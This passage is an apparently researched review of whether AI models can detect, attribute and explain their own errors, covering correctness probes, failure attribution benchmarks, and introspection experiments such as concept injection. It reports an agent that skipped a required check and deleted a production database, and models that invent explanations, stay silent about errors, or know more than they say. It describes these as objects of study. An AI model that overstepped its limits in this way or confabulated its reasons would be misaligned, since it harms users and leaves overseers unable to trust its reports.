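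*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested whether a probe tracks the correctness of an answer or the model's own judgement of it. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about films, several times each. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question, asked the model to judge both, and then looked at the wrong answers it confidently endorsed and the right answers it confidently rejected. A probe that tracks correctness should score the rejected right answers higher, while one that tracks the model's judgement should score the endorsed wrong answers higher.

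Lu built a simple probe from the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers in one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight tests, the probe tended to score the wrong answers that the model endorsed higher, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. Its scores tracked the model's opinion, although its training labels recorded only whether answers were correct. Lu then estimated separate directions in the activations for truth and for self-judgement. The self-judgement direction worked across subjects every time, while the truth direction always scored below chance, so it tended to rank the answers backwards on these cases.

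The models may still have some information about the errors they endorse. Lu tested only linear directions in fairly small models, on questions the model sometimes got right. Within a single subject, maths, the truth direction did work for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The weak signal that Kumaran and colleagues found for successful revisions also suggests that activations contain information beyond the verdict. But a developer who wants a probe to catch silent errors has to test it on errors the model endorses, because a good average score can come entirely from errors the model would have admitted anyway.

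### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would test current reasoning models on errors they made themselves. Two models of similar accuracy would each judge both models' answers, right and wrong, with half of each set labelled as the judge's own work and half as the other model's. If a model misses more of its own errors than the other model misses of those same errors, whatever the label, then the weakness that caused the errors also keeps the model from detecting them. Better prompts and honesty training would then help little, and the agent would need a different checker or new evidence. If the label makes the difference, a developer could show the agent its own work as somebody else's. The scoring should also record whether the model told the user about the error or only corrected it.

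Such an experiment has to be large, because good models make few errors. Estimating the share of missed errors to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 errors, and a model that is right 94% of the time makes that many in about 6,400 tasks.

For agents, the researchers should run the check twice, once right after the faulty action and once after the agent has seen the action's results. A trivia player gets no sign that an answer was wrong, but an agent may find that a table is empty or that a command fails. If agents detect errors poorly before they see the results but well afterwards, developers should focus on making agents look at what they have done, as the Opus 5 agent did when it stopped to check for damage.

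To support the second view, researchers also need a probe that passes Lu's test on larger models by finding errors the model confidently endorses in a subject the probe wasn't trained on. Success would mean the model holds information about its errors that it might be trained to report. If more flexible probes also fail, the case for outside checks becomes much stronger, at least for errors of this kind.

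## Can it find the step that caused a failure?

An agent that knows its run has failed still has to work out where it went wrong. Researchers call this task failure attribution, which means using the run's transcript to identify the earliest step whose error caused the failure. This is harder than checking a single answer because a run can have dozens of steps and the damage may show only long after the mistake. The mistake may also look reasonable when the agent makes it, as the Opus 5 agent's database comparison did.

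### A definition that needs a second run

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of the step that caused a failure. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the agent succeeds when everything before that step is kept the same, its action at that step is replaced with a correct one, and it carries on from there. The root cause is the earliest decisive error.

"Step 12 caused the failure" means that the run would have succeeded if step 12 had been different. A transcript can suggest whether that is true, but someone has to change the step and run the agent again to find out. The title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) makes the same point.

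One rerun isn't enough, because agents behave partly at random. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, although nobody has changed anything. The agent might have succeeded on a second try even with the error left in. A fairer measure of a step's effect is

P(success | step corrected) − P(success | step left as it was).

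Suppose a developer reruns an agent 20 times with step 12 corrected and 20 times with the original step 12, letting it choose all later steps again each time. If 18 of the corrected runs and 6 of the uncorrected runs succeed, correcting the step raises the success rate from 30% to 90%. A single corrected run could have succeeded by luck.

The developer also needs a way to judge success, which is difficult when several results may be acceptable, as Huo and colleagues point out. The test also has to start with the files, databases and outside services as they were just before the step. If the agent deleted a production database, the developer has to run the test on a copy.

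### Why two experts can blame different steps

Suppose a company tells an agent to clear out old test data, and the run goes like this:

1. The agent lists the storage volumes and finds one called data-1.
2. It assumes that only the test environment uses data-1. In fact, production uses it too.
3. It plans to delete data-1 and create an empty volume in its place.
4. Its instructions require it to check what uses a volume before deleting it. It skips the check.
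5. It deletes data-1.
6. It reports that the test data is gone.

If the agent had looked up the volume's users at step 2, it would have made a different plan. If it had run the check at step 4, it would have discovered the production system and stopped. Either correction would have saved the data, so the failure depended on both errors. Under the definition, step 2 is the root cause only because it came first.

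An expert who thinks it's fine for agents to work from guesses, as long as they check before doing anything irreversible, won't count step 2 as an error and will blame step 4. Another may blame step 5, where the loss became final. All of them can agree on what happened and how every rerun would turn out but still disagree about what a competent agent should have done, so more reruns won't settle the disagreement.

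Which step the agent blames affects what the user does next. Blaming step 2 suggests labelling the volumes more clearly, while blaming step 4 suggests having a program enforce the check. If the agent reports only one error, it leaves out one of these fixes.

The definition also works poorly in the opposite case, where each error alone would have ruined the run. Suppose an agent writes a sales report for the wrong month and in the wrong currency. If someone corrects the month and the agent repeats the currency mistake, the report is still wrong. The same is true if someone corrects the currency and the agent repeats the month mistake. Under the definition, neither error is decisive, so the run has no root cause.

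*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagree about which steps led to a failure. Three experts independently reviewed the same 289 logs from multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles, such as planning or writing code, share a task. They marked each step that they thought had led to the failure, gave a reason, and wrote down what the agent should have done. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one.

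Some of this disagreement may come from how the experts marked the logs rather than from different but equally valid views. They could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert and a lenient one would differ even if they agreed on the main cause. They also spent only about half an hour on each of the longer logs and may have missed things. Still, a benchmark that accepts only one step per run will reject some answers that a qualified person would defend.

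The new benchmark accepts several steps as answers. It ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model from 0 to 1 on how closely its own ranking matches, with the top places counting most. Each model analysed each log three times, and the researchers combined the results. On the longer runs, which average 33 steps, five of the six models scored between 0.37 and 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. On the shorter runs, which average 8 steps, the best model scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random guessing.

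In and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that models are good at attribution and that flaws in earlier benchmarks made them look worse. Their score gives partial credit where the older benchmarks gave none, so the numbers aren't comparable, and the best score on the longer runs was only 0.44 out of 1. A more useful result is that mixing models from different developers raised that score to 0.50, a gain that an agent misses if it relies only on its own diagnosis.

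### Naming the agent is easier than naming the step

The most widely used benchmark, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It has 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and for each run human annotators named one responsible agent and one decisive step. Of these runs, 126 come from systems that an algorithm assembled, and they average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from systems that people designed, and they average about 29.

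The benchmark came with three ways of prompting a model to act as judge. In all-at-once prompting, the judge reads the whole log, then names the agent that made the mistake and the step where it happened. In step-by-step prompting, the judge goes through the log in order and decides at each step whether the mistake has just happened. In binary search, the judge chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the process on that half. Judges named the right agent more often when they saw the whole log, but named the right step more often when they went step by step. The paper's explanation is that naming the agent requires broad context, while naming the step requires finding one detail, which a model easily loses in a long text.

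Recent models do better, but they still name the right agent more often than the right step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted several of them on part of the benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). On the long runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. On the short runs, it scored 67% and 51%. The percentages imply that there were only 28 long runs, so Opus 5 found the right step in 10 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 11, which is too small a difference to rank the two models.

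Naming the agent is easier than naming the step partly because one agent may take many steps, which leaves fewer agents to choose from. A judge can score well by always blaming whichever agent acts most. With a single coding agent, like the one at PocketOS, there is only one agent to blame, so only the step-level figures are relevant to self-diagnosis.

### Checking each step, then trying a repair

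A system can check each step against explicit rules instead of asking for a verdict on the whole log. FlowFixer, the system presented in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does this for workflows, which are chains of steps that people assemble on platforms such as Dify and n8n. A language model writes the rules, and a program checks them against the record of the run. For a step that plans a trip, the rules might require that the itinerary isn't empty, that the step runs after the one that gathers travel information, and that the cost stays within the user's budget. A step is more suspect the more of its rules it breaks. It is also more suspect the earlier it comes, because an early mistake can affect more of the later steps.

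This is close to the first view's approach, except that a language model writes the description instead of a developer. That saves work, but a model that misunderstands the task may write the same misunderstanding into a rule.

FlowFixer then proposes a repair and runs the repaired workflow. It fixed 71.3% of the failures, more than any other method compared. A successful rerun shows that the repair works, but the diagnosis behind it can still be incomplete. In the deletion example, enforcing the check at step 4 would protect the data even if nobody noticed the false assumption at step 2. Zheng and colleagues report that another system, DoVer, uses interventions to test hypotheses about what caused a failure. This comes closer to meeting the definition.

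*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's task into smaller ones. Its system, AgentScope, first summarises the purpose, action and result of each step and records which steps depend on which. A language model then checks separately for each of ten kinds of failure, such as an action that doesn't match its stated purpose or a pointless loop. Finally, the system picks the candidate failure that best explains why the run failed.

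Bi and colleagues inserted a fault into each of 303 originally successful runs, then tested AgentScope on them. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, AgentScope identified the faulty step in 28% to 31% of the runs. The same models identified it in only 2% to 4% when they had to assess the whole log at once.

The inserted faults were of the same ten kinds that AgentScope looks for, which gave it an advantage. Step-by-step prompting did much better than all-at-once prompting with one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, but its 17.8% was still well below AgentScope's 33% to 35%. On Who&When, with GPT-5.1, AgentScope did no better than step-by-step prompting. Both found the right step in 25.4% of the short runs. In the long runs, AgentScope found it in 22.4%, compared with 24.1% for step-by-step prompting.

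Bi and colleagues attribute the Who&When result to the benchmark's labels. The benchmark usually marks the first mistake, whereas AgentScope picks the one with the most effect on the outcome, and with GPT-5.1 this was often a later step in the same chain of errors. In the deletion example, it might pick step 5 and be marked wrong because the labeled step is step 2. Their complaint is fair, but an agent that always reported the final step would tell users little that they couldn't already see from the damage.

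### Signals inside the model that reads the log

The most visible problem in a run often comes well after the step that caused it. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the following steps on failed attempts to recover. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. A judge that scores each step separately will tend to blame the failed recovery.

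Their method, SOAP, corrects for this using the activations of a model that reads the log. It gives each step an error score, then raises a step's score if later steps with higher scores relied on it. SOAP estimates this reliance from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier text. Suppose the wrong click has a score of 0.5 and the final failed retry has 0.9. If the retry is the only later step that relied on the click, SOAP can add up to 0.9 to the click's score, which would bring it to 1.4, above the retry's score.

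With Qwen3.5-9B as the reader, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs and 34.5% of the long ones. When asked for the step all at once, the same model was right in 17.5% and 11.5%. SOAP computes its scores without labelled steps, but the researchers used some labelled runs to choose its settings.

Zheng and colleagues tested more directly whether a model has information about the failing step that it leaves out of its answer. They ran the logs through seven small open models and trained linear probes on the activations to pick out the labelled step. When prompted, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14% of the short runs, but a probe on its activations found it in 48%. On the long runs, the figures were 7% and 29%. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

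The probes can't show everything the name implies. They were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, while the prompted models had no such training. A probe could therefore have learned which kinds of step the annotators tended to blame, much as the correctness probes in Lu's study learned the model's opinion.

A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers found the parts of the network that paid most attention to the failing step, then passed the step those parts picked out to the parts that produce the answer. Qwen 7B then named the right step itself in 30% of the short runs and 11% of the long ones. So some of the information was already in the network and could reach the answer, although the researchers had again used labelled runs to find the right parts.

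Jin and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict this. They found that the activations at root-cause steps largely overlapped with those at other steps. On their measure of separation, 1 means two clearly distinct groups and 0 means heavy overlap. No unprocessed representation, whether from activations or from a standard numerical summary of the text, scored above 0.17 on the long runs or 0.03 on the short ones.

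Both findings can be true. The separation measure compares whole lists of activations, and most of those activations probably reflect things like the topic or the tool in use. A trained probe can detect a single useful pattern among them. So the cause of a failure may leave a pattern in the activations that is detectable but not prominent.

Jin and colleagues trained their own method, ReCast, to make that trace easier to detect, using about 1,500 failed runs and 1,000 successful ones. Training raised the separation scores to 0.59 and 0.29. The table compares how often different methods found the right step on Who&When.

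| Method and model that read the log | Short runs | Long runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 6% | Jin and colleagues |
| Step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 19% | Jin and colleagues |
| Prompting, Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | Zheng and colleagues |
| AgentScope, GPT-5.1 | 25% | 22% | Bi and colleagues |
| Probe, Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 29% | Zheng and colleagues |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
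| ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | 45% | 33% | Jin and colleagues |

The studies used different subsets of the runs, so small differences between their results mean little. But a strong model that only reads the text does about as well as the methods that look inside smaller models, and every method in the table finds the right step in fewer than four out of ten long runs.

ReCast did far better on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it found the right step 91% of the time after training on other runs from the same benchmark. On the benchmarks it hadn't trained on, its accuracy was between 27% and 45%. A developer whose agent fails in unfamiliar ways can expect results closer to the lower figures.

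### Agents that reflect on past attempts

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing self-diagnosis. The researchers were interested in agents that attempt a task repeatedly and try to learn from their failures. The benchmark has 1,821 recorded attempts at text games, household chores, online shopping and other simulated tasks. A model has to determine whether an attempt contains a failure worth fixing, mark the steps where it happened, and explain what went wrong. Two AI models wrote the reference answers, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the main failures.

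GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B got the first question right about 94% of the time but answered all three correctly for fewer than 30% of the attempts. The researchers had kept only attempts in which their detectors found a failure, so a model that always answered yes to the first question would probably have scored well on it. When the mistakes were subtle, as in planning a group trip, the models noticed them only 60% to 66% of the time.

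The benchmark also tests whether a correct diagnosis helps agents avoid similar mistakes. Huang and colleagues gave agents a recorded failure to learn from, then put them in a situation where they could make a similar mistake. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of tests when the model had answered all three questions correctly, and in 37.3% of the other tests.

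Finding the right steps but misunderstanding them seemed to be worse than not finding them. The published figures imply that agents avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time when the model had marked the right steps but explained them wrongly, compared with about 40% when it hadn't found the right steps at all. This is only a correlation, and some failures may be both harder to explain and harder to avoid. Still, an agent may mislead users by pointing to the correct line of the log but giving the wrong reason for it.

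### Testing an agent on its own runs

Even BenchTrace isn't strictly a test of self-diagnosis. Its attempts come from a mixture of models and agent programs, so the model answering the questions may be reading about another agent's failure. The other attribution studies here treat the judge as an outside reader of a finished log. The judge may sometimes be the same model as the agent, but the published scores don't separate those cases. Their results measure how well a model can diagnose a run from its log, and an agent's account of its own run could be better or worse.

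A direct comparison could use the same two-model design as the test for single answers, with models A and B each diagnosing both its own failed runs and the other's. The advantage of diagnosing one's own run would be

½ [(A on A's runs − B on A's runs) + (B on B's runs − A on B's runs)],

where each term is the share of runs in which the model names a right step. If A gets 45% on its own runs where B gets 38%, and B gets 40% on its own where A gets 37%, the advantage is 5 points. The formula compares the two models on the same runs, so neither gains from having easier failures to explain, and any difference in their general skill cancels out.

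Both models would have to see the same text. If A could read its own private reasoning and B got only a summary, A might do better just because it had more information. Each model should also diagnose its own runs twice, once at the end of the original session and once in a new session with only the log, to test whether the session itself makes a difference. To avoid relying on one annotator's idea of the root cause, the researchers should rerun each failure with individual steps corrected, and count a step as a cause if correcting it clearly raises the success rate.

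The number of runs needed is an obstacle. Reliably telling a 50% success rate from a 40% one takes nearly 400 failed runs in each group, about twice as many as Who&When contains, and researchers would have to rerun each one many times. Simulated tasks would reduce the work, because a program can reset them to any step and judge the result automatically.

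## Does a model know anything about itself that an observer does not?

When a company's agent deletes a database, the company can ask the agent why, or give the log to another model and ask that one. If both are equally likely to be right, the other model is the better choice, because the company can pick the strongest one available and can also ask several. Asking the agent is better only if it has privileged access, meaning an advantage over an outside observer. Barak and colleagues expected a confessing model to have this advantage but hadn't measured it.

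A developer could export an agent's private reasoning with the log, so the interesting case is information that is in the model's weights but that the agent never writes down. A fresh copy of the model has the same weights, so the most useful comparison is between that copy and an equally capable model with different weights.

### Predicting your own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with short answers that are easy to check. They asked a model questions such as whether its answer would be even or odd if it had to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6. In a separate session, they gave the same model the sequence itself and checked what it wrote. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical and just continue the sequence. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

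Without training for the task, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%. For the main test, they trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict itself and GPT-4o to predict Llama, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. Models could still predict themselves after further training changed their behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its answer internally and then identify the property it was asked to predict.

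Song, Hu and Mahowald disputed this kind of evidence in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which tested models' judgements about language. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) summarises their argument that a model predicts another model better the more similar they are, and that a model is most similar to itself. Suppose three models agree with Llama on 60%, 70% and 80% of prompts and predict its behaviour correctly 40%, 45% and 50% of the time. If that linear trend continues, a model that agrees with Llama on every prompt would predict it correctly 60% of the time. If Llama also predicts itself with 60% accuracy, it has no advantage beyond similarity. Song and colleagues found no such advantage in their tests.

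On this account, the agent may still be the best available predictor of its own behaviour, but a similar model, such as another version from the same developer, might do nearly as well. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think this shows that they are aware of their own processing.

A more pressing problem for agents is that the method of Binder and colleagues failed on harder tasks. Their models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories. An agent's run has dozens of steps and depends on outside results, so it is more like a story than like the next number in a sequence.

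### Planting a thought

Self-prediction tests compare what a model says with what it does. Lindsey instead changed what was going on inside the model and checked whether its report changed too. His method, concept injection, works like this:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers the request "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same request with other words. The difference, v, is a vector that represents bread.
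2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. From just before that question until the end of the reply, add a multiple of v to the activations h at one layer, so that the network continues with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

The model succeeds only if it writes a coherent reply, names the right concept and says that it notices a thought before it mentions the word.

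The conversation up to the reply is the same whether or not the researcher injects anything, so a reader can't tell from the text whether an injection took place. With the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. The model therefore has privileged access in a limited sense, because it sometimes reported a fact about itself that no reader of the text could have known.

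The model missed most injections. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the vector for oceans, and the model denied detecting a thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Very strong injections produced garbled text.

Lindsey tested whether an injection just makes the model more inclined to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions with the answer "no". The model didn't say yes more often. He also tested whether the model claims to notice a thought only because that lets it talk about the injected concept. When told to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. Random vectors, even at about four times the usual strength, produced a claimed detection in only 9 of 100 trials, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

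The controls cover only the model's claim to have noticed something and the concept it names. Opus 4.1 also described one injected thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that the model may invent such details.

### Noticing something without knowing what

A model's claim to have noticed something is better evidence than its naming the concept. Adding a vector for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has recognised anything, but doesn't push it in the same obvious way towards saying that somebody has tampered with its activations.

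*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) separated the two in large open models, using 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the control runs, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Even with no false alarms in 30 runs, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

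Even at the best layers, Qwen named the injected concept correctly in only 13.9% of answers and Llama in 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were not close in meaning to the injected concept. If a model had detected the concept imprecisely, it should have guessed a related word, such as "cake" for "bread".

Most of the correct names seem to come from the injected vector pushing the model's wording toward the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen reported injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less, especially when they had injected it in the later layers. Correct names also came later in its replies than wrong guesses, 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer, compared with about 12. Apparently the model first detects that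 something is unusual and then searches for a word, and if the injection continues long enough, it supplies the right one. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may sense that something has affected them but invent what it was.

Some of the detections are probably also spurious. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At its best layer for detection, under a strong injection, it claimed in 29% of answers to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were below its detection rate at that layer, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain all the detections, but 53.9% probably overstates how often Qwen detected an injection.

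### From the activations to the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the parts of the network that detect an injected vector. In Gemma 3 27B, they found features they call gates, which promote the answer "No" by default. An injected vector activates a very large number of other features, each responding weakly to disturbances in a certain direction. Together, these features suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

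When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They tested naming separately by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought about something, which the model then had to complete. Resetting the gates reduced its success at this only from 57.7% to 46.2%. So noticing and naming depend on largely different parts of the network, which agrees with the evidence from Qwen and Llama.

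The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, began to distinguish injections from controls after the stage that used pairs of better and worse replies, according to tests of versions published from several stages of its training.

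The same training also teaches models to deny having inner states, which hides some of what they detect. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests raised its detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single extra vector into the model improved detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Both results support the second view.

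*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in three smaller models, using a task that needs no judge. The researchers marked ten places in a text, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and read the model's choice from its first output token. The models picked the right place in 44% to 66% of injected runs on average, compared with 10% for guessing. One group of attention heads mostly affected whether a model reported any place, and another affected which place. When the researchers reset the first group, the models tended to answer "none" even if the second group still carried information about the location.

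Those scores are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Llama 3.1 8B also reported an injection in 37% of the runs that had none.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no evidence that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could detect changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered the activations while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked whether anything had changed. In 11,216 paired trials, the models' answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara also compared each model's reports with those of a copy that saw only the visible text, a comparison that matters to a company that has logs. No model did better than its copy.

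The activations still contained the information, since a linear probe on them detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model that Ferrara had trained to report alterations detected nearly all of them, including kinds it hadn't been trained on. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial, so its answers scored 0.5, but it stated lower confidence when he had altered its activations.

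The two studies probably disagree because they interfered with the models in different ways. Zou and colleagues added concepts that the models could locate well, but the models did worse than chance with random vectors of the same size. Ferrara's methods included scaling activations, setting them to zero and adding noise, none of which introduces a recognisable concept. Small models may be able to notice certain planted concepts but not interference in general.

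Even among ordinary concepts, models report some much more easily than others. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Gemma detected the vector for trees 97% of the time but never detected the one for monuments. Macar and colleagues found that when a concept's vector strongly promoted the concept's own word, the concept also tended to have the property that best separated detected concepts from undetected ones (rank correlation 0.61). A belief about the scope of an access token has no single word of its own, so it may be among the harder things for an agent to report.

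### "Did you mean to say that?"

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to questioning an agent after something has gone wrong. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word it brought to mind, but he wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. It usually answered, correctly, that the word was an accident.

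Next, he added the vector for bread to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the planted reply. Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intended more often. A vector for another word had less effect, and adding the bread vector after the planted reply didn't produce a similar change. So the model answers partly by checking the word against what it had computed earlier. An observer with the log would see the same text with or without the vector, and so would have no reason to change its answer.

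This result is better evidence for privileged access than self-prediction is, because similarity between models can't explain it. A perfect copy that read the log without the injection would also label the word an accident. The result also suggests that an agent could sometimes report accurately whether an action was the one it had been preparing to take.

But when the model accepted "bread" as its own, it also made up an explanation of how the word had come to mind, when in fact Lindsey had put it there. The same reply therefore contained a claim of intention grounded in earlier activations and an invented reason for that intention, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording which was which. Likewise, the PocketOS agent might have been able to report correctly that it hadn't meant to touch production, and still have invented its account of why it thought the volume was safe to delete.

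The effect was largest just over halfway through the network's layers, whereas injected thoughts were easiest to detect about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms of this sort. Success on one test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will answer a different question about itself.

### Reasons a model learned without being told

To test whether a model can report its real reasons, researchers need a case in which they know those reasons. Plunkett and colleagues created one in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights. They found that the models could report the weights fairly accurately and that further training improved the reports.

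Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with open models, so that they could look inside. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each choosing among things of one type. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might choose washing machines by five attributes, including noise and price. An option's value is

U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where each x is an attribute scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each p is a random weight that can be positive or negative. Because the weights are random, common sense about washing machines doesn't reveal them. The model saw pairs of options and learned to pick the one with the higher value, but no training text stated the weights.

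In separate sessions, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They also used a standard statistical method to estimate the weights from its choices. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights measures how faithful the reports are.

Qwen3-32B learned to choose as intended well before it could describe how it chose. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between the weights behind its choices and the intended weights was 0.82, but its faithfulness, or how well its reports matched its choices, was 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report anything. An agent could therefore follow a habit reliably without being able to describe it. In the same experiment, smaller Qwen models never recovered faithful reports, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended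 up with reports that tended to contradict their choices.

Atkinson and colleagues think the reports improved because the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that put information into words could use them. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B. Its reports became much more faithful than when they trained all 40.

The experiment also tested grounding directly. The researchers trained small adapters, each for one new character. They built half on the early version of the model, which reported badly, and half on the later version, which reported well. All the resulting models chose accurately. For each part of an adapter, the researchers estimated how much it contributed to making choices and how much it contributed to describing them, then calculated how similar the two lists of estimates were. A score of 1 means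 the same parts matter in the same proportions, and 0 means the lists are unrelated.

For example, if an adapter had only three parts, and they contributed (3, 1, 0) to choosing and (3, 0, 1) to reporting, its score would be 0.9. If they contributed (0, 1, 3) to reporting instead, the score would be 0.1, because the report would come mostly from the third part, which contributes nothing to the choice.

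Across 32 pairs of adapters, the average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. To check that the shared parts mattered, the researchers took the parts most important for one task and switched on only those for the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to restore the same share of the adapter's effect. Their reports depended on many of the same parts as their choices, so they weren't correct just by luck.

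The test works on groups of models but not on single models. Scores among the faithful models had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a faithful model one standard deviation below their average would score 0.08, the same as a typical unfaithful one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some faithful models with low scores may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are faithful but not grounded. The preferences were also far simpler than an agent's reasons for acting, because they consisted of five attributes and a formula that adds them up.

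These reports also may not be about the model itself. The model might have learned that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise, like any other fact about a character, and used that fact both to choose and to report. The report would be grounded by the usual definition, but it would show only that the model can state a fact it has learned.

A model's report can also be grounded without the model having privileged access. The researchers recovered the weights behind the model's choices by watching it make 16 decisions per character, and an observer with the same data could do that too. The report would still be useful, because asking the model takes less work. Lindsey favours a definition from a paper by Song and colleagues, which counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same resources or fewer. By that standard, a grounded report is most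 valuable for a rare action, because an observer has few examples to learn from. If an agent has deleted a production database only once, a developer can't estimate its reasons from repeated decisions.

### From a planted thought to an ordinary mistake

Concept injection adds a concept to the network's activations that is unrelated to the conversation. Lindsey suggests that a model may notice it by checking whether its activations fit the rest of the context. But a mistaken assumption usually fits its context. If the PocketOS agent assumed the volume was part of staging, that belief agreed with everything else about a job in the staging environment, so a mechanism that detects mismatches would not have caught it.

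This ability might work better when an agent's output conflicts with what the network has already computed, as seemed to happen with some of the records that Qwen3-8B invented. A better-trained agent might be able to report such a conflict. The ability is therefore more promising for catching fabrication than honest misunderstandings, which probably account for many of the errors users need explained.

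An explanation also has to connect a thought to an action, and a model could be right about what it believed but wrong about how that belief affected what it did. Self-explanation training involves asking a model why it did something and checking the answer, but none of the injection experiments do this.

Users also ask their questions after the event. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and others that imitates this by injecting a concept only during the first part of a conversation. Afterwards, Qwen 32B detected the injection only 0.3% of the time. The rate rose to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in such models. The way a user asks may therefore greatly affect what an agent can report about its own past.

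None of these studies includes the models that now run most coding agents. Lindsey's experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the others mostly used open models. The most capable models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, but among the rest, more capable models didn't consistently do better.

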